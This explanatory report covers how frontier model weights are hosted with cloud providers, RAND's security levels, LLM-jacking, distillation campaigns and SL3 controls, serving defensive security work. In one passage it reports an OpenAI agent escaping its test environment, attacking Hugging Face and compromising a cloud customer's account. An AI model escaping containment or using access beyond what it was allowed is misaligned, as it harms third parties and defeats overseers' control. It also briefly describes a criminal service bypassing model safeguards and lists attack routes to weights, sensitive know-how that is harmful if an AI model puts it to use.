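# Hosting frontier AI model weights with cloud providers: security requirements, costs and incentives

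## What does it mean to host a model's weights with a cloud provider?

Hosting a model's weights with a cloud provider means keeping a copy of a trained AI model on another company's computers and running it there. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually owns the weights. The provider owns or operates the computers. It is often a hyperscaler, one of the very large general cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft), and sometimes a neocloud, a newer and smaller firm that mainly rents out AI chips.

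Developers rent computing power because data centers that house tens of thousands of AI chips are expensive to build (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). Some developers, such as Meta, supply most of their own computing power. The others keep their weights in another company's buildings, on machines run by that company's staff and administration software. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum essay about the developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Habryka (2025) argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply its computing power. Even if a developer fully secures its own offices, its weights can still be stolen from a rented server.

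### The weights and their size

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications. In a typical step, it multiplies a list of numbers *x*, which represents the text so far, by a table of weights *W*, then applies a simple function to the product *Wx* and passes the result to the next step. The architecture specifies the number, order and width of these steps. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the largest models at the time had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights.

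The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, or one terabyte at one byte per weight. One with three trillion weights would take up six terabytes at two bytes per weight. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, also gives a size in terabytes, relying on an outside estimate for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

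RAND considers the large size of model weights an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a leak of the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The argument is somewhat weaker against a thief who is already inside, since a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all of the cost of training it, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture, parts of which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

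### Why a running model needs its weights in the clear

Ordinary encryption can protect the file in storage and as it travels over a network, but not during inference (running a trained model to answer requests), because the chip has to multiply by the actual values in *W*. Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data without decrypting it, would solve this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. They conclude that the weights must be fully decrypted for the computation.

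A language model writes its answer one token at a time. In *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of how cloud companies serve such models, Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) describe each new token as requiring another pass over all the weights in memory. The decrypted weights therefore stay exposed in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs. A frontier model is also too large for one chip, so operators split it across a group of chips, and a busy service runs many such groups at once.

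Hosts also have reason to make more copies of the weights to start models faster. Noor and colleagues report that starting a model from scratch can take from tens of seconds to minutes, largely because the machine must first download the weights over the network. An operator who wants to add capacity quickly will therefore want to store the weights close to the chips. A single site may then hold the weights in two forms, encrypted on disk and usable in memory, and a thief can target either. The main proposal for protecting the weights in memory is confidential computing, which uses hardware to block the machine's operator from accessing that memory.

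### Three parties with different secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference computation. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and architecture. This is usually the developer, though a firm that adapts a base model with its own data may own the result. The data owner is the customer or end user who sends the prompt. The service provider supplies the machines. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret without having to trust the other two parties, and the data owner wants the same for prompts and answers. The service provider wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see the weights, prompts or answers.

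A system can protect the customer's data and leave the model's weights exposed, or the reverse, because the two follow different paths through the machine and need separate designs. Cloud companies' privacy assurances mostly cover prompts and answers, because they are written for the customers who own that data. For example, a promise that nobody at the provider will see a hospital's records does not cover the weights of the model that processes them.

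### Four ways to host a model

The oldest arrangement is infrastructure-as-a-service, in which the developer rents virtual machines, AI chips, storage and private networks and builds its own inference service on them. The provider runs the buildings and hardware. The developer runs the software that loads the weights and sets the rules for which programs may obtain the decryption keys. However, the system that stores those keys is commonly rented too, so the developer controls the rules for access to the keys but often doesn't run the system that holds them. The provider also keeps the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which an operator can shut down a service, duplicate it or change its security settings. The developer decides how many sites hold copies of the weights, within the capacity it has rented.

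On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, the provider runs its own service and sells access to the model through it. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the processor of inference data on Bedrock and sets the usage limits. AWS tells customers that it does not share their Bedrock data with Anthropic. Usable weights of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, must therefore be in the memory of machines that Anthropic does not run. Control of the keys to the stored weights file depends on the contract between the two companies, whose public comparisons cover customers' data rather than these keys. The provider needs a copy of the weights wherever it runs the model, so the number of sites with copies tends to grow with the provider's business.

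Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) announced in May 2026, falls between rental and resale. Customers reach and pay for it through their AWS accounts, but Anthropic operates it, and customer data goes outside what AWS calls its security boundary. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that it differs from Bedrock in its features and in who operates the service. Two customers who both say they use "Claude on AWS" may therefore depend on different operators. The security boundary marks responsibility for data and does not show who owns the building that houses the chips.

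In another arrangement, a partner builds a site or a cluster largely for one developer. Among Anthropic's deals, the nearest example is Project Rainier, which it launched with Amazon. A dedicated site can reduce the number of other customers who share the hardware, and it lets the two companies design the building around one model. The partner's staff still need physical access to replace failed parts. A dedicated cluster can also span several sites. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, from October 2025, describes Rainier as hundreds of thousands of chips across multiple data centers in the United States. As with rental, who controls the keys depends on whose software loads the weights.

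Lastly, a customer or a government may run the model on infrastructure that it controls. RAND lists this "on-premises deployment" separately from a developer's public internet service because another organization runs the model independently. Each such customer adds at least one site. If the customer also holds the keys, it effectively has the weights, and the developer has only a contract to protect them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see confidential computing as a way to deliver a model to a customer's own machines without handing over the weights, which would let the developer keep control of the keys.

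### Where the weights sit today

Anthropic spreads its work across several hosts. In April 2026 it announced a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and said that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). The deal covers multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, the vast majority of it in the United States. Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner.

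Later the same month, Anthropic signed a deal with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and committed more than $100 billion to AWS technologies over ten years. It already used over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and more than 100,000 customers ran Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic also described Claude as the only frontier model sold through all three of the largest clouds. So at least three hyperscalers help deliver the model, and customers can reach it through Amazon in two ways, each run by a different operator.

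OpenAI's best-known host is Microsoft. Heim and colleagues cited the two companies' collaboration, as it stood in 2024, as an example of a strategic partnership between a leading developer and a hyperscaler. An outsider can infer from such a partnership whose data centers a developer is likely to use, but not which of those data centers hold the weights. Nor can an outsider infer this from Anthropic's gigawatt figures, which measure electrical capacity for training and inference together.

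Habryka inferred from where customers can buy Claude that Anthropic's weights go out to a large number of ordinary data centers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS and Google Cloud offered the model in a wide range of regions, and in November 2025 Microsoft had just added it to Foundry. His conclusion is plausible, but a model that is available in a region is not necessarily stored there. A regional address fixes where a request enters the network, and the operator may pass the request on to chips somewhere else. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, the web address for Claude Platform on AWS includes the name of an AWS region, although Anthropic processes the data outside the AWS boundary.

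The Amazon agreement is stronger evidence because it includes an expansion of inference, not just sales, in Asia and Europe. A chip cannot run Claude without the weights in its memory, so once the new inference capacity is in use, there will be usable weights on both continents, regardless of how the weights are stored.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka's essay in a comment. He wrote that Anthropic applies the security standard its policy requires, called ASL-3, to every environment where it deploys models, including cloud environments, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. His silence on partnerships is reasonable, since a list of sites would also help anyone trying to steal the weights. As a result, outsiders don't know how many copies of the weights exist, though they know the main hosts and roughly which parts of the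 world they cover.

### Who has to protect what

Cloud companies call the division of security work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". When a developer only rents machines, the provider is responsible for the building, the hardware and the separation between one customer's machines and another's. The developer is responsible for its own software, its staff's accounts and the rules on who may decrypt the weights. When the provider sells the model through its own service, it also takes on most of the software duties, and the developer has to rely on agreements and audits for things it would otherwise do itself.

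The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows in more detail how duties are divided between provider and developer in systems with confidential computing. The provider must guarantee that the hardware accurately reports which program is running and that nobody has leaked the secret key used to sign this report. The developer must check the report, confirm that the program is the one it authorized, and trace where the weights go inside it. Some duties fall outside the hosted system. The white paper warns that an insecure backup may defeat all of these protections. The provider cannot make up for a backup that the developer has failed to secure.

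Handing part of the work to a large cloud provider can improve security. RAND observes that organizations get a variety of protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and it accepts a cloud provider's data center as adequate physical security at its lowest security level. A young developer running its own server room would probably do worse. But a developer that uses a cloud provider gives up the ability to check the provider's security directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find it difficult to verify how a provider restricts its own operators, and those restrictions matter more as the expected attacker becomes more capable.

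### RAND's attackers and security levels

Calling weights "secure" means little without saying which attackers they are secure against. Most of the debate about weights now uses the scale from RAND's study, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints both sets of definitions.

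| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Who this covers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; able groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely stop most |
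| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely stop them |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely stop most |
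| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most |

The budget grows a millionfold from top to bottom, while the assurance gets weaker. For SL5, RAND says only what one "could plausibly" claim, and in 2024 it added that no one could yet achieve that level. Even stopping "most" operations can still leave a model at risk, because RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a defense stops 99 percent of such operations and that 100 independent operations target the same model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

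The levels also depend on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from governments, AI companies and the security industry about how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker, and used their answers to assign protective measures to levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a standard that auditors could use to certify a company. A developer's claim to meet SL3 is therefore a self-assessment unless the developer names someone who checked it.

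That assessment has to cover every place that stores a copy of a hosted model's weights. RAND warns that even if a system is otherwise well defended, a thief can still take the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A developer that meets SL3 in its own offices and at two cloud providers, but only SL2 at a third, has therefore secured the model only to SL2.

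## How does stealing weights differ from other abuse of a hosted model?

RAND's security levels measure how well a system resists attempts to steal the weights. But in most of the abuse of hosted models that companies and governments reported in 2026, the weights stayed on the provider's machines, and the abusers used a stolen key, a false account or a hijacked server to get answers from the model.

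### Running a model at someone else's expense

Each request a program sends to a hosted model includes an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. In LLM-jacking, a term the security company Sysdig coined in 2024, criminals steal such a key, or a login to a company's cloud account, and run AI models at the victim's expense. Jamie Collier of Google's Threat Intelligence Group told journalists in Warsaw that his team saw only a few cases at the start of 2026 and now sees an organized market, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

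Collier's group and Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, published their findings on November 2, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report as saying that some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or about 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, roughly $2 per call.

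Some thieves collect keys that programmers left in public code and test them with requests too small to set off an alert. More often, thieves start with a stolen cloud credential. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on, so even a company that doesn't use AI can receive a large bill for it.

The stolen access then goes on sale. Help Net Security reports that one group breaks in and another pools the keys and sells subscriptions. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google infers from that gap that the service can profit only by using stolen keys. SecurityBrief US, citing another Google study, reports that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 and that some password-stealing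 programs now look for the configuration files of coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, by the security vendor Pillar Security, describes a similar supply chain for hijacked models, from scanning to resale.

METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon (METR, 2026). The researcher had put the agents' dashboard behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written code silently disabled the login and left the page open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for its API key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 in usage of public models.

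METR took so long to notice partly because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and produce many spurious errors, so heavy traffic looked normal. The model's developer had also granted the access for free, so METR received no bill, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. After tracing the source, METR replaced the credentials. Its investigation found nothing compromised beyond the one key.

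The thief got one of METR's less valuable keys. METR keeps keys for public models separate from keys that give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or a model's hidden reasoning. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems at length. They seemed to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models. METR found no sign that they reached anything private.

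### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same with a hosted model by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers. This requires a great many answers but not the weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek chose its requests carefully. It asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria,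 then used the grades to train its own model by trial and error.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The resellers also spread their requests over Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so distillation is a problem for hosts too. AWS, for example, doesn't pass its Bedrock customers' data to Anthropic, so neither company can see the whole pattern alone. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI developers.

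Outsiders cannot fully check these accusations. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

The US government has since made the same charge. On April 23, 2026, the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, listed as NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, to the heads of federal departments. Asia Times quotes the memorandum, in which the office's director, Michael Kratsios, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

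In September, three US security agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic had named. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that all six extracted billions of tokens from American models from late 2024 onward, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training a model, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

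An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system, can slow the theft of weights but does little against distillation spread over thousands of accounts. A frontier model's weights occupy a terabyte or more, while ten billion tokens of output, at about four bytes of text per token, come to only 40 gigabytes. Those tokens also leave the system as answers to customers, which the service exists to provide.

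### Harmful customers, restricted models and hijacked accounts

Some abusers don't need stolen credentials because they can sign up like anyone else and use the model for harm. Google describes HONESTCUE, a malware family that experimentally calls Google's Gemini model to write code for the next stage of an attack. It also describes Xanthorox, a criminal service that claims to run its own AI model but relies on commercial models whose safeguards its operators have bypassed. In both cases the host still runs the model, so it can refuse the requests, log them and close the account.

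A developer may also restrict a model to selected users because of what it can do. The restriction works only if everyone with permission to use the model keeps their access secure. In April 2026, people without permission gained access to a restricted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, through a contractor. This is more serious than a stolen key to a public model, since the intruder gets abilities that the developer had decided not to sell openly. But the developer can still withdraw the contractor's access.

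A break-in to a customer's cloud account is closer to weight theft. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and compromised a customer's account at Modal Labs, a New York cloud company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* that the customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code inside its isolated environments. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the platform itself "was not compromised in any way".

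Bubna's distinction is fair for assigning blame, but it would not help a developer who had weights in that account. A developer that rents machines and runs its own inference software is a cloud customer, so an intruder who takes over an account that can read and decrypt the weights can copy them without breaching the provider's platform. LLM-jackers already take some of the same steps, though what they can steal depends on the compromised account's access. After breaking in, they search for more credentials and set up hidden accounts, and in one intrusion the attacker also carried out cloud storage operations linked to data theft, according to Help Net Security.

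### Why a provider can cancel a key but not a copy

In the table below, the entries on weight theft follow from how a model runs, since there is no confirmed case to draw on.

| Abuse | What the abuser gets | Can the provider revoke it? | Do safeguards and logs survive? | How the victim notices | Who loses money | What the provider can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jacking and resale | Use of the model for a time | Yes | Yes, but the logs name the victim as the user | A bill or a jump in usage | The customer, or whoever gave free credit | Cancel the key; look for hidden accounts |
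| Distillation | Answers, and a model trained on them | The accounts, but not the saved answers | On the original model; probably not on the new one | Patterns across many accounts | The developer, through a stronger rival | Close accounts; worsen the answers; share evidence |
| Harmful use by a customer | Help with an attack or fraud | Yes | Logs do; the customer may trick the safeguards | Misuse filters or outside reports | The customer's victims | Close the account; improve the filters |
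| Unauthorized use of a restricted model | Abilities not on general sale | Yes | Logs do; safeguards depend on the version | Unfamiliar users or requests | Possibly nobody directly | Withdraw the access; check what the intruder asked |
| Break-in to a cloud account | Whatever the account can reach | The access, but not copied files | The provider's logs usually do | Strange logins or programs | The customer | Isolate the account; help to investigate |
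| Weight theft | The whole model, to run anywhere | No | No | Signs of copying, or the copy turning up | The developer | Protect the remaining copies; help to trace the stolen one |

The provider's servers check the key on each request and do the computation on the provider's own chips, so a stolen key stops working once the provider cancels it, wherever the thief is. The Jet Night service has announced several outages, which Google's researchers think happened because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

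Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without sending the provider anything. Changing every password at the provider protects the copies still there but doesn't affect the stolen one. The main exception is when the thief gets only an encrypted file, which is useless as long as the decryption key stays safe. The developer can make this protection more lasting by re-encrypting its own copies with a new key and destroying the old one.

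A thief also avoids most of the safeguards. A hosted service typically checks prompts and answers with separate filters that run on the host's servers, and a thief has no reason to run them. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can train the model further until it stops refusing. Neither the developer nor the provider has logs of the stolen copy's use, so they can't find out later what the thief used it for.

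The victim of weight theft may not know about it, because copying the file leaves the original in place and the service runs as before. LLM-jacking usually shows up on a bill, and when METR had no bill, it missed $600,000 of use for three weeks. Weight theft never produces a bill, but it can be traced in records of who read the file and how much data left the building, if someone kept those records and checks them in time.

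### How far the contrast holds

A large distillation campaign is closer to weight theft than to LLM-jacking because it is irreversible. When Anthropic closes a distiller's accounts, the distiller keeps every answer it has saved and any model it has already trained. If the distiller then publishes that model's weights, they can spread as freely as stolen ones. Anthropic also expects distilled models to lack the original's safeguards.

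Weight theft and distillation still differ in how much the thief gets and how long it takes. Asia Times quotes Kratsios as writing that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also argues that their abilities may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. A distiller has to query the model repeatedly, and each query is another chance to catch it. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. By contrast, a thief copying a one-terabyte weight file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection has the whole model in about two and a quarter hours unless someone stops the transfer.

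A provider can also disrupt a distillation campaign while it is under way. The September advisory recommends looking for accounts that run around the clock without the pauses a human would take, or new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately. Help Net Security reports that, for suspected distillers, the agencies suggest varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning or quietly passing the requests to a weaker model. This risks giving wrongly suspected customers worse answers without telling them.

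Once attackers have collected a model's answers, the remaining response is mostly to punish them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in April 2026 that would require assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Stolen weights also make distillation easier. Whoever has them can query the model without limit or the risk of an account ban, and can see the exact probability it assigns to every possible next token, which is a richer training signal than text alone. A rival developer who steals the weights therefore gets most of what distillation would provide, as well as the original model.

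The need for expensive hardware limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model more than whether they can use it at all. A hypothetical model that takes up one terabyte needs at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice more, to leave room for the text being processed. That rules out most amateurs, but not a criminal group with money, let alone a state. Two servers with eight such chips each might be enough for a small number of users, though serving millions of people would take far more. A thief could also rent the machines under a false name or use someone else's. Google's researchers already list setting up AI chips in victims' accounts among the ways LLM-jackers make money.

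Stolen weights also go out of date, whereas a distiller can switch to each new release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A year-old copy may be worth little to a company that wants to sell the best model. But it can still write malware or help with a weapon as well as it could when it was new, unless defenses have improved since then.

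The strongest challenge concerns algorithmic secrets, the methods a developer uses to design and train its models. Stolen weights give the thief one model, while a better training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Such a method is also small enough that limits on large data transfers may not stop it. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

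Whether model weights or training methods are worth more to a thief depends on who the thief is. A rival developer with plenty of chips and skilled staff could gain more from the methods, because it can use them repeatedly. A criminal group, or a state with few chips, could do little with a training method but could run a finished model immediately. A cloud provider can do more to prevent the theft of weights, because it holds them wherever it runs the model, while much of the knowledge about training is in the developer's own code, documents and staff. If the developer trains on rented machines, though, the training code is also on the provider's hardware.

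### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of early November 2026, no outsider is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading developer's current closed model, either from the developer or from a cloud provider. The nearest confirmed cases are leaks that happened after developers had given copies of the weights to other organizations. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

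The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A careful thief would leave the service running normally, so the developer might never find out. If it did, it might have reasons to stay quiet, such as an ongoing investigation or the effect on its customers.

Incentives may also explain part of the gap. A criminal can sell a stolen API key within hours to people who need no hardware of their own. Stolen weights are harder to turn into money, because the thief has to run them or find a buyer who can. Criminals may therefore be leaving weights alone because keys pay better, so their restraint is weak evidence that the weights are well protected. An intelligence service doesn't need to profit from a stolen model and would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

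## What must a provider do to stop criminals and ordinary insiders?

Criminals who now make money from stolen API keys could turn to stealing hosted weights as soon as someone offers a good price for a model. SL3 is the level on RAND's scale meant to stop both these criminals and insiders. People disagree about whether a provider's staff count as insiders in developers' security policies, but a technician who can open the server is a risk either way.

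### How a thief could reach hosted weights

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. The researchers found real attacks that had used the vast majority of these methods. They included a few others because several experts reported cases that never became public, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge. RAND wrote the list for developers, so the last column of the table applies it to a cloud provider.

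| RAND's category | Number of vectors | Where a provider is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Unpatched virtualization or management software |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Administrators' passwords and login tokens |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or backdoors in login and key-management systems |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten backups, outdated ways of logging in |
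| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in the software that runs the model |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapped cables, signals that leak from hardware |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Server halls, discarded drives, technicians' devices |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hardware makers, software vendors, maintenance firms |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribed, threatened or planted staff |

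Many of these routes run through a few parts of the provider's business. Administrator accounts are the most direct, since an administrator can often copy a machine's disks or change who has access to it. Virtualization software, which divides one physical server among several customers, runs underneath the developer's software. Whoever controls it can usually read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, including decrypted weights, unless the hardware prevents this. Staff also use separate management networks to start, update and repair servers remotely, and these work even when the developer's software is switched off. Technicians physically handle the drives and chips, and suppliers provide the hardware, its built-in software and much of the maintenance.

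Several of the cases RAND cites followed such routes. In 2023, Chinese spies used a flaw in Microsoft's cloud to obtain a key to its customers' data. The same year, Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, more than the combined size of several frontier models. The large 2013 breach of the retailer Target came through a heating and cooling contractor. A breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

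Recruiting an insider is also easier than many people assume, because the recruiter can lie. RAND notes that an adversary can pose as anyone, appeal to a cause the employee already believes in, or present a bribe as payment for trying out a product. The adversary can also ask for a small favor, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee for doing it. Other insiders do damage by mistake. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

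RAND scored each attack method by how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders, though not for states, which left 30 for SL3 to address.

### What SL3 requires

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, lists 262 security controls for meeting SL3, aimed at 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST maintains for federal information systems. It expects that organizations can introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

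The 2024 study described SL3 in short entries such as "insider threat program", which two companies could interpret very differently. A developer and a provider can take a list of specific controls and write into their contract who is responsible for each. Large cloud companies also know the NIST catalogue already, because the US government uses it to approve cloud services.

RAND's 2024 study lists the main groups of measures, which apply in addition to everything required at SL1 and SL2. RAND wrote the study for developers and did not divide the work between developer and provider. In practice, the division mostly depends on who operates each system. A developer still cannot leave the provider out, because SL3 also requires the supply chain to be as secure as the developer itself.

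### Copies and keys

Every copy of the weights needs protection, so it helps to keep fewer. SL2 allows weights only on servers, not laptops, and requires the organization either to prevent stray copies or to search for them regularly. SL3 adds central management of storage and dedicated devices for the weights. The developer has to decide how many sites get the model and delete versions it no longer needs. The provider has to find the copies its own systems make automatically, such as disk snapshots, backups and caches close to the chips, and destroy old drives before they leave the building. On a resale service such as Bedrock, the provider also chooses which machines load the model, so it has to do most of this work. However, keeping fewer copies makes new servers slower to start.

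Encryption protects a copy of the weights only from people who cannot get the key. At SL2, RAND requires 256-bit encryption, secure key storage, and authentication before anyone can use the keys. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and RAND recommends limiting access to the weights by role and privileges.

If the developer sets the decryption rules but rents the provider's key system, the provider must ensure that its administrators cannot change those rules or use a key unnoticed. On a resale service, the provider may control both the rules and the key system, unless the contract leaves the keys with the developer. Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted weights in a running server's memory, which encryption in storage does not protect.

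### Approval and restricted access

SL3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, which RAND defines broadly to include reading the weights, changing any code that can access them, and changing any setting that affects the system's security. A provider would therefore need a second person's approval to update the virtualization software on the relevant servers. The developer has to apply the same rule to its own engineers. SL2 already requires a physical security key for such actions, and a new login if the last one is more than about a minute old.

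Two-person approval can stop a lone insider, or a thief who has taken over one account. It does little if the second person approves every request without reading it, or if one engineer can skip the procedure by declaring an emergency. Providers need some emergency access to repair a failing service, but they should limit how long it lasts, record what the engineer did and tell the developer promptly.

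Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights, so under SL3 they use software that runs the model for them and makes the weights hard to copy. Every extra function in this software could contain a flaw, and RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The software should therefore be simple and contain as little outside code as possible.

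The developer has to build this software for its researchers, and the provider needs something similar for its operators. An operator could, for example, restart a faulty server or read its error messages, but not log in to it or save the contents of its memory. Cloud companies often move a running virtual machine from one server to another, which copies everything in its memory. A provider should switch that function off for machines that hold weights, or at least put it under the same approval rules.

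RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified. A provider with many sites and staff working around the clock would struggle to meet that limit if every operator with access to the servers counted. Restricted software makes it easier, because most operators can then do their jobs without access to the weights.

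### Monitoring, staff and outside tests

The provider can see administrators' logins, hardware changes and traffic leaving the building, while the developer can see which of its programs requested a key and when they loaded the model. An unauthorized copy may leave a trace in only one of these records, so the companies have to share them. SL3 requires both people and software to monitor sensitive actions, and frequent comparisons of each machine's settings with a known good version. It also includes honeypots, which are decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to access.

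The provider must also keep its data centers guarded or locked at all times and regularly search them for intruders and unauthorized devices. Such devices can be easy to overlook. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the machine it is plugged into.

Each company has to vet and train its own staff, but the provider has more people to consider, including technicians, system administrators and contractors. RAND calls for an insider-threat program, security training and a way for employees to report concerns. Checks at hiring will not catch someone a criminal recruits years later, so the program has to continue throughout employment. It also has to cover maintenance firms. In RAND's description of SL3, the supply chain that an organization monitors includes air conditioners.

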